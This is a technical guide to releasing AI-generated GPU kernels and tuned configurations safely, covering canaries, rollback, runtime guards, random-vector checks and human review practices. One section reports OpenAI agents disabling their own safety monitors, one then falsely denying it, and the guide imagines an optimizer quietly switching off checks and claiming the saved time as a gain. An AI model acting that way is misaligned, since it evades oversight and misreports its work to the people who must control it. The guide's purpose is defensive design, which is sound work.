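For a group of model servers, a configuration canary is a few machines running the new settings. A database is harder to canary because one main machine often handles all the writes. The team can first try the settings on a machine that only answers read queries. On the main machine, the team can only compare performance before and after the change. Google considers such comparisons risky, since anything else that changed in the meantime can look like an effect of the new settings. Switching back and forth between the old and new settings on similar days makes the comparison more reliable.

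Some settings allow a smaller start. For example, the team could first turn off PostgreSQL's synchronous_commit for only 1% of log entries.

A canary release works only for harm that appears quickly and stops after a rollback. The damage from turning off fsync may appear only after a power failure, and a rollback doesn't repair it.

Rollback also requires enough machines to run the old version. Suppose a service needed 100 machines with the old configuration and needs 80 with the new one. If the team has already given up the other 20, a rollback overloads the remaining 80. The same applies to a faster kernel, so the team should keep the spare machines until it trusts the change.

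### How a bad file spread through Cloudflare

On November 18, 2025, a faulty configuration file generated by a database query disrupted much of Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other companies' sites. An automatic tuner that publishes its own settings could cause the same kind of failure, though no AI system had recommended this file.

The file lists the features of a request that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a bot sent it. Cloudflare (2025) describes what happened:

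1. The query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's software sent each new file to every machine.
2. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed access permissions in the database. The query then returned duplicate rows.
3. The file normally had about 60 features, but the faulty one had more than 200.
4. The program that routes traffic had reserved memory for only 200, so it crashed when it read the file.
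5. Customers' sites began to return errors at 11:28. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, and all services by 17:06.

The engineers had made the permission change gradually, updating one part of the database at a time. This did not protect the network, because a faulty file from any updated part went everywhere at once. The gradual update also made the fault harder to find, because each run of the query could produce a good file or a bad one. The network therefore kept recovering and failing, and the engineers at first suspected an attack.

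An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but nobody stopped the new files until 14:24. Besides detecting errors quickly, monitoring software therefore has to link them to the latest configuration change and undo that change.

Cloudflare says that in this outage and another in December 2025, the change reached the whole network in seconds without passing through any test stage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, published in May 2026, describes a new system that releases most configuration changes gradually and rolls them back automatically if monitoring finds a problem. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the old one. Cloudflare also built backup access to 18 important internal services, because its engineers' own tools depended on the network that had failed. Any team should make sure its rollback switch works while the service is down.

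A team with an automatic tuner should treat every file the tuner generates as a release. Simple checks for duplicates and for the 200-feature limit would have stopped Cloudflare's file before it left the database. Automatic checks matter most for fast tuners such as OnlineTune, whose three-minute cycle is too short for a 39-minute canary or a human review.

### Faults that cause no errors

Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the routing program, which returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots then turned away real visitors. A canary that measured only the error rate would have passed on those machines.

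A wrong kernel often fails without reporting an error. If a softmax kernel miscalculates, the model server still returns a complete sentence with a success code. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's small trial release in August 2025 didn't reveal the wrong tokens.

The team can monitor the system's outputs, for example the average length of answers and how often users ask for another one. A bot score of zero for all traffic would have stood out immediately. But a fault that spoils one answer in 500 barely changes these averages, so the team also needs to check the kernel's arithmetic.

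### Safeguards while the kernel runs

The simplest safeguard is a short piece of code, called a guard, that checks the input's shape, number format and memory layout before the kernel runs. The guard calls the new kernel if the team has tested it on that combination, and the reference otherwise.

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar mechanism, apply(), for AI-written kernels in language-model servers. It looks up the input's shape in a table of test results and runs the fastest kernel that met the error limit. The original kernel remains as a fallback, and engineers can switch apply() off. The lookup took one to two microseconds per call and added less than 0.8% to request time.

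Meta's system can also fall back to the chip vendor's library where a generated kernel is slower. According to the *KernelEvolve* paper, one generated convolution kernel ran 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's on the shape it was tuned for, but only 0.63 times as fast on a much larger one.

Guards can also be too strict. Baseten found that a check on memory layout had been sending part of the image generator FLUX.2 to a slower fallback. A new kernel that accepts this layout reduced response times by 2.3% to 4.0%. A team should therefore count how often each guard triggers the fallback. A sudden increase may also mean that the traffic has changed. The fallback needs regular tests too, or it may no longer work when the team needs it.

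A guard based on shape cannot detect values that make a kernel overflow. Counting NaNs and infinities in the model's final scores catches many such cases and adds little overhead. The team should compare the count with the old version's, which may also be above zero. If the kernel could turn NaNs into ordinary numbers, the team has to count them in the kernel's input as well as its output.

For wrong but ordinary numbers, the team can recompute a random sample of calls with the reference. Suppose the service calls a kernel a million times a day and one call in 1,000 is wrong:

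| Share of calls recomputed | Checks per day | Wrong results found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | One every ten days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | One a day |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Ten a day |

If the reference takes three times as long as the new kernel, recomputing 1% of the calls adds 3% to the kernel's total running time. The server can save the inputs and have another machine rerun the calls, so that users don't wait. Since a purely random sample contains few unusual shapes, the team should sample some calls of every shape.

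When one of these checks fails, the server should save the input, switch that shape to the reference and alert an engineer. The saved input then becomes a permanent test.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

A matrix product can be checked without calculating it again. The method comes from Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, who published it in the 1970s. Suppose a kernel has multiplied A by B and returned C:

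1. Choose a random vector r with one entry, 0 or 1, for each column of C.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare Cr with A(Br).

If C is correct and nothing is rounded, the two vectors are equal, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If they differ, C is wrong.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the kernel returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors:

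| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The check misses this error half of the time, and no error is more likely to be missed. Suppose one cell is wrong by d, and any other wrong cells in its row contribute a total of s to the difference between the two results. The results for that row differ by s if the entry of r for the cell's column is 0, and by s + d if it is 1. Since d is not zero, s and s + d cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely entries exposes the error.

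With ten independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,024, and with twenty, about one in a million. These bounds hold for all matrices, including inputs that no tester thought of. The server must choose the vectors only after the kernel has finished, so that the kernel's errors can't depend on them.

For matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, one trial needs about 50 million multiplications, while the product needs 69 billion. The saving in time is smaller because the GPU still has to read all three matrices. On the H100 from the earlier example, reading them takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, while computing the product takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Checking 1% of the calls with one trial each would therefore add about 0.2% to the total time for all calls. The GPU can test several vectors each time it reads the matrices, so ten trials don't have to take ten times as long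 as one.

Rounding weakens the check. It makes Cr and A(Br) differ slightly even if the kernel is correct, so the team has to accept differences up to a limit t. If d is larger than 2t, s and s + d cannot both lie within the limit, and each trial still finds the error at least half of the time. A smaller error may pass every trial. This analysis ignores rounding in the check itself, which the team can keep small by using a more precise format.

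The limit has to be quite large, because Cr adds up the rounding errors of about half the cells in a row. Suppose A and B contain random numbers between 0 and 1 and the kernel returns C in bf16. Each cell is then about 1,024, with a typical rounding error of 2. The errors of 2,048 cells partly cancel, so their sum is about 2 × √2,048, or 90. With 4,096 rows to compare, the limit should be about five times that, or 450, to avoid frequent false alarms.

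| Fault | Size of the error | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A whole row left at zero | About 2,000,000 in the row's sum | Practically always found |
| One cell left at zero | 1,024 | Found in half of the trials |
| One cell 10% too large | 100 | Almost never found |

The method is therefore good at finding missing rows and misplaced tiles, including the row that the textbook kernel leaves unwritten. Recomputing a sample with the reference works better for detecting a loss of precision.

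Other operations also have checks that take little compute. Each row of a softmax's output must add up to 1, apart from rounding, so a sum of 0.75 would have exposed the padding bug described earlier.

### When to test again

A kernel can become incorrect or slow even if nobody edits it. Simpson (2026) points out in *TLX.ops* that the best way to optimize a kernel depends on the GPU, the shapes and the changing workload. The compiler also matters.

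| Change | What can happen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler or library | The same source code becomes different machine code | Kernel tests, race checks and timing |
| New driver | The driver may translate the kernel's PTX differently | Kernel tests and timing |
| New chip | Memory limits, number formats and the best tile sizes change | All tests and the staged release |
| New model | The kernel receives new shapes and larger or smaller values | Tests on those inputs and the whole-model test |
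| New traffic pattern | Prompts get longer, or batches larger | Timing, peak-load tests and the guard's list of shapes |

A configuration also needs new tests after a database upgrade or when the data has grown a lot.

Some systems choose or compile kernels at run time. Xing and colleagues describe a matrix multiplication kernel by GPT-5 that tries four tile configurations on the GPU and keeps the fastest for the current input. Small timing differences could lead two servers to run different configurations. The apply() mechanism compiles its less common kernels only when a request needs them, so the server's compiler matters as well as the test machine's. A team should test every configuration such a kernel can choose and use the same compiler on the test machine and the server.

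Large companies often adopt new chips. Meta, for example, plans four generations of its own AI chip in two years, according to its April 2026 post about *KernelEvolve*. The company also automatically rebuilds its kernel test environments when a compiler or library changes, so new candidates run on current software. Kernels already in production need to be retested on the updated software too.

The guard can enforce these rules. Xing and colleagues' format records which GPU types and software versions each kernel supports, and the environment in which each test ran. If the guard compares this record with the server it runs on, it will automatically send calls to the reference after a driver update until the kernel has passed its tests again.

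### What three pipelines do, and what their makers leave out

In a September 2026 post, Li and colleagues described how Databricks' Proteus system checks its kernels. It keeps some tests hidden from the agent, uses up to three different timers, and remeasures the winning kernels. It also records which shape each speedup applies to, so that a production kernel can combine several specialized versions. For the language model Qwen 3.5 122B, the resulting kernels were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM. The post does not mention shadow runs, canary releases, rollback or live monitoring, and it does not say whether the kernels serve customers.

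Meta has gone further and already runs its generated kernels in production. The April post reports over 60% higher throughput for an advertising model on NVIDIA GPUs and describes the system's final output as "ready for production deployment". But it doesn't explain how Meta releases the kernels or what would trigger a rollback. The paper lists automatic deployment as a future goal.

Meta's two accounts also differ on what counts as correct. The post mentions "bitwise accuracy", while the paper describes tolerances, such as 10⁻⁴ absolute and 5 × 10⁻⁴ relative for the convolution kernel. The paper's version is more plausible for fast kernels.

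*FlashInfer-Bench* explains in the most detail how a generated kernel gets into a server, but its evidence from actual use is thin. Xing and colleagues replaced one operation, a fused RMSNorm, in a server running Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged the time of four requests for each setup. These are the results at a batch size of 64:

| Kernel | Time of the kernel | Time of a complete request |
|---|---|---|
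| Original | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Both generated kernels were slower than the original. In normal use, apply() should have kept the original, but the researchers chose the kernels themselves to test the mechanism. They conclude that a kernel's speed carries over to the whole request. The kernel that was slower per call did slow the request more, but not in proportion. Gemini's kernel lost about a third as much time per call as GPT-5's, yet it slowed the request by only 5 milliseconds, compared with 121. Four requests are too few to explain this difference.

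The benchmark also accepts a low-precision kernel if a chosen share of its outputs, for example 95%, is within the tolerance. The row that the textbook kernel leaves out at 129 tokens is only 0.8% of the output, so a similar fault in an 8-bit kernel could pass and reach users through apply(). Recomputing a sample with a stricter comparison would catch it.

Databricks and Meta may well use shadow runs and canaries without mentioning them, since large companies often have a general release process for all software. But neither company reports in its post how many generated kernels passed every test and then failed in production. That is the number another team would most need to decide how long to run its own canary.

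## What human reviewers should approve and what evidence they need

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from tests, proofs and staged releases is enough. Cross reports that at Together AI, an engineer must approve every kernel change the company's agents make, however well it did in testing. The company has not published how this review works. An engineer could approve a change after studying the test results for two hours or after ten seconds, so the rule alone is weak evidence that the changes are safe.

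### Reading code for a missing barrier

Few people can reliably tell whether a kernel is missing a barrier, and software can do much of this check in minutes. If a kernel accesses shared memory in 40 places, a reviewer has to consider 780 pairs of accesses (40 × 39 / 2) and work out for each pair whether two threads can use the same cell at the same time. Compute Sanitizer flagged all 220 kernels with this kind of fault in Sakana AI's archive, while the experts who wrote FlashAttention-4 missed the race in their code.

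Reading the code still helps reviewers see where a speedup comes from. Anyone reading the ReLU kernel would be suspicious that it returned its input unchanged whenever the shape matched the test's. A short formula such as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is even easier to check. Reviewers should read a kernel to understand its main idea and use tools to check the timing of threads.

### Four questions for a person

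A validator can check whether a kernel meets its contract, but not whether the contract fits the service. For example, if the contract for an RMSNorm kernel guarantees finite inputs, the validator will accept a kernel that turns NaNs into ordinary numbers. But an engineer may know that another team uses those NaNs to detect broken training runs, in which case the contract is wrong.

A person also has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. If a kernel cuts response times by 4% but needs 10% more memory, no test can determine whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because that depends on how full the GPUs are and how much users care about delay.

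The possible harm matters as well. Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day and a faulty kernel makes one answer in 500 wrong. If nobody notices for three weeks, users receive 420,000 wrong answers. Switching back to the old kernel takes minutes, but it doesn't correct those answers or the decisions people based on them. The same fault in a tool that suggests titles for photos would do little harm.

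Finally, someone has to decide what to do when the checks are inconclusive, as KernelAudit's were for 147 of 716 candidates. The old kernel still works, so the default should be to keep it. But the reviewer has other options:

- If a tool ran out of time, the team can give it more time or check fewer sizes.
- If the tests covered only some shapes, the guard can send all others to the reference.
- If the tool does not support an instruction in the kernel, the optimizer can try a version without it.
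- If the kernel saves only 1% of the running time, the team can drop it, because a day of an engineer's work may cost more than the speedup is worth.

### How carefully people check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it by having 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

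| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Rating an X-ray is a different task from approving a kernel, so the percentages don't carry over. Still, a reviewer who sees "all tests passed" before looking at anything else is in a similar position, and even a senior engineer could probably be misled.

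People also review less carefully when they have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally need review before they become part of the program. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

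The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table combines these shares with the growth in volume.

| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, for the same period |
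|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

(These are rough numbers, since the shares are rounded and may not start from exactly the same months as the volume.)

The number of changes no person had reviewed therefore grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. This suggests that reviewers have time for a fairly fixed number of careful reviews and mostly approve extra work quickly.

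Reviewers still checked AI-written code. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

### What the revert rate misses

Despite the thinner reviews, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable for the code they studied.

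The constant share of reverted changes is weak evidence about kernels. The company sells customer-support software, in which users can see many of the faults. A team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. If a kernel makes one answer in 500 slightly worse, nobody may ever notice or find the cause, and the kernel counts as a success. A constant share also means that the number of reverts grows with the number of changes, so at three times the volume, users could experience three times as many faults.

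He and colleagues also note that counting reverts misses many defects and service incidents, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. They add that the company may have used AI mainly for safer changes. For kernels, the share of recomputed results that exceed the tolerance would be a better measure than reverts, because it doesn't depend on a user's complaint.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in review in code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use.

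The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, it was 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the others. The rate fell for both groups, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation, although some AI use in the second group may have gone undetected.

Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved most attention. When an AI system had commented on a change, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid.

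This can save time, but it makes the human check less independent. If the same model writes the kernel, explains it to the reviewer and suggests what to look at, one mistake can affect all three steps. Using a different model helps somewhat, but models can reach very different verdicts. In *KernelBench-Verified*, two AI judges both flagged only six of the 48 kernels that at least one of them flagged. A reviewer should therefore see the test results as well as any AI summary.

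### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer with half an hour needs a short report with the doubtful points first. It could contain:

1. The contract, with any changes since the last approval highlighted.
2. Every check that failed at first, did not run or was inconclusive.
3. The shapes and values that the tests covered, next to those that occur in production.
4. A short explanation of why the kernel is faster.
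5. The gain for the whole service, with the difference between two runs of the old version for comparison.
6. The rollback plan, and the date when someone last tried it.

The program that runs the checks should write this report from its own records. The optimizer may contribute only the explanation in point 4, which the report should label as the optimizer's. Explanations matter for ordinary speedups too. A kernel that skips a third of its work is only about 1.5 times as fast, far below the impossible speedups that Li and colleagues flag automatically at Databricks.

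Reviewers can counter automation bias by writing down what would be unacceptable before they see the verdict, such as a speedup without an explanation or an untested prompt length. A team can also measure how well its reviews work by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty kernel whose release is blocked whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers reject six of 20 such kernels, their estimated detection rate is 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even at 54%, reviewers would miss nearly half of the faulty kernels, so their sign-off can't replace tests.

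### What companies require

LinkedIn uses AI agents to develop Liger-Kernel, an open-source library. According to ZenML (2026), which collects case studies of language models in use, the agents write new kernels, connect existing ones to new models and improve their speed. For some of the connections to new models, people only had to review the work.

The quality of such a review depends on what the tests accept. A reviewer who sees only that a kernel passed the Liger-Kernel test with an absolute tolerance of 10,000 learns very little. Asking why the tolerance is so large would be more useful.

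Meta maintains its own version of the Triton language, fbtriton, which it uses for training and inference across its services. According to a post on the PyTorch blog, AI agents bundle changes from the main Triton project by risk, and the bundles then go through three levels of validation. Sorting changes by risk lets Meta spend more effort on the dangerous ones.

Amazon's rules are harder to establish, because the company disputes much of what the press has reported. In December 2025, a disruption in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions affected a tool that shows customers their costs. After the Financial Times linked the incident to an AI agent, Amazon said in February 2026 that the cause was user error. According to the company, an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for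 production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several outages, and more than 22,000 users reported problems in one of them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that a senior vice president planned to require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists and said in its own post that reports of new approval requirements are false.

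The two sides also disagree about the causes. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that this reference was deleted before the meeting. In its post, Amazon acknowledges only one incident involving AI tools and none involving AI-written code. In the incident it acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

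If Amazon's account is right, the AI system gave advice and a person carried it out, so a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented the incident. The same could easily happen with a database setting from an old manual, so an approval rule should cover recommendations as well as code.

The reported rule would also have assigned reviewers by the author's rank, but the harm a change could cause is a better criterion. Rank is somewhat relevant because senior engineers usually know more about how a system can fail, but a junior engineer's change to a test machine still needs less scrutiny than a senior engineer's change to a payment database.

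### An optimizer must not change its own checks

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The other removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring off.

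The company does not know whether the agents followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. For a team that runs an optimizer, the remedy is the same either way. An agent told to reduce overhead could, without intending any harm, switch off the recomputation of sampled calls and report the saved time as a gain.

As with the validator and its tolerances, the optimizer's account should not have permission to change the contract, guards, release limits, monitoring or approval rules. It may propose changes to them, but a person has to approve those changes separately from any kernel. In a combined pull request, the reviewer could easily miss a single line that raises a tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² among 900 lines of kernel code.

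Permissions are not enough on their own because they can be wrong, as they were in Amazon's account of the December disruption. A separate program should regularly check that the monitors are running and restore the old version of the service if they stop. An agent's report that monitoring is on should not count as evidence, as OpenAI's second case shows.

### Four changes and who should approve them

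The table applies these ideas to four changes. The first raises the number of requests a model server handles together from 32 to 48. The second replaces an RMSNorm kernel in a model that serves users, and the third replaces one in a training run. The last turns off PostgreSQL's synchronous_commit for an event log.

| Change | Evidence | Approver | Rollback plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 32 to 48 | Enough memory for the longest prompts; the slowest 1% of requests stay within their limit; no unusual change in answers; canary through a daily peak | Automatic, within a range that the service's owner has approved | The server returns to 32 as soon as a limit is exceeded |
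| Inference kernel | Contract tests, race check and, if possible, a proof; new timing of the winner; whole-model test; shadow run and canary | A kernel engineer who did not run the optimizer, and the service's owner | The guard sends all calls to the old kernel, which stays installed |
| Training kernel | The same kernel tests; gradients for each layer; several training runs with the old and new kernels | A kernel engineer and the person responsible for the training run | Restart from weights saved before the change |
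| synchronous_commit off | Maximum loss in a crash; list of the affected data; power-cut test | The owner of the data | Turn the setting on again; restore lost entries from another source, if there is one |

In the earlier example with 8,000-token documents, this change to the batch size would raise memory use from 33 to 49 GB, even though it looks harmless. The owner therefore approves a range once, such as 16 to 48, after someone has tested 48 with the longest prompts. An automatic tuner can then choose any value in that range, but a value of 64 would need a new approval.

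The inference kernel needs approval from both the kernel engineer, who can tell whether the tests fit the kernel, and the service's owner, who knows which inputs occur and how much harm a wrong answer would do. They should review different things, since two people reviewing the same thing may each rely on the other to catch mistakes.

A fault in the training kernel may be much more expensive, although no user sees it directly. Suppose a run uses 1,000 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour, and the team discovers after three weeks that the gradients were slightly wrong. Repeating those three weeks would cost about $1 million. If the team has deleted the weights from before the change, it has to start further back. The approvers should therefore agree on how long to keep those weights. They should also schedule comparisons with the old kernel during the run, so that a fault wastes days of training instead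 of weeks.

The people who use the event log should decide the durability setting, not the engineer who runs the tuner, because only they know whether they can accept losing log entries in a crash.

### Automatic approval or sign-off for everything

The argument for requiring a person to approve every change is that nobody knows all the gaps in a validator. An optimizer may find a new exploit, and a person may notice that something looks odd even when every check passes. Changes that seem routine can also be dangerous, as Cloudflare's bot-detection file was. If every change needs approval, nobody has to predict which ones are risky. Cross explains that Together AI has its rule for kernels because a correctness bug in one can cause an outage.

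The main argument against requiring human sign-off on each proposal is volume. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference* describes agents that keep a service tuned as models, traffic and chips change, so they continually propose new changes. OnlineTune's three-minute cycle produces 480 configurations a day, which would take a reviewer eight hours at one minute each. At that rate, reviewers would probably approve most of them silently, as He and colleagues observed.

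Suppose an optimizer proposes 400 changes a month, 20 of them high-risk, and the team has 40 hours for reviews. Reviewers would have six minutes per change if they reviewed everything. If the team automatically approves the 380 low-risk changes once they pass their checks, reviewers can spend two hours on each high-risk change. Suppose also that a six-minute review finds 10% of faults and a two-hour review finds 60%.

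| | Faults per month | Cost of each | Harm avoided by reviewing everything | Harm avoided by reviewing only high-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes | 3.8 | $1,000 | $380 | $0 |
| High-risk changes | 1 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |

Reviewing only the high-risk changes avoids almost six times as much harm as reviewing every change. This advantage depends on the team sorting changes correctly by risk. If the team mistakes a faulty high-risk change for a low-risk one, nobody reviews it, whereas a six-minute review would have had a 10% chance of finding the fault. In this example, universal review is better only if the team makes this mistake about five times a month.

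The example also assumes that a longer review finds many more faults. If a two-hour review finds no more than a six-minute one, the advantage disappears. This is another reason to insert faults deliberately and measure how many reviewers catch.

Automatic approval is therefore sensible for a change that meets all of these conditions:

- It stays within a range that a person has approved.
- Any harm would show up quickly in measurements that the team already takes.
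- A rollback would undo the harm.
- It does not affect the checks, the monitoring or the way changes are classified.

The batch-size change meets these conditions. A new kernel usually doesn't, because it can return wrong numbers without affecting any ordinary measurement. Together AI's rule is therefore reasonable for kernels, at least as long as there are few enough finalists for people to review each one properly. Its system tests hundreds of candidates in a single run, but people only need to review those that might go into production.

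He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. A team can track this code by reviewing a random sample of automatic approvals. In the example, a 5% sample contains 19 changes a month. If one change in 100 is faulty, the sample would include a faulty one only about every five months. The sample is more useful for finding changes that should not have been classed as low-risk, because a reviewer can recognize these even if they work correctly.

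### Records and responsibility

The dispute over Amazon's outages shows why a team should record its decisions as it makes them. Months later, it can be hard to establish whether an AI system proposed a change, what the engineer knew and who approved it. A useful record contains:

- the exact source code and compiled program, and which model and prompt produced them
- the versions of the contract, validator, compiler and driver
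- all test results, including the failed and inconclusive ones
- the names of the approvers, what each of them reviewed and their reasons for accepting any open doubts
- the conditions under which the approval expires

The record should be stored where the optimizer can add entries but not edit or delete them. For an automatic approval, the record should include the version of the rule that applied and the name of the person who approved the range.

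Responsibility should match what each person could reasonably judge. The service's owner can answer for the contract and the accepted risks, and the engineers who maintain the validator can answer for its known gaps. Blaming the approver for a missing barrier that no tool detected would give reviewers a reason to reject everything or to stop writing down their doubts, without making the next kernel safer. An investigator would need those doubts more than any other part of the record.
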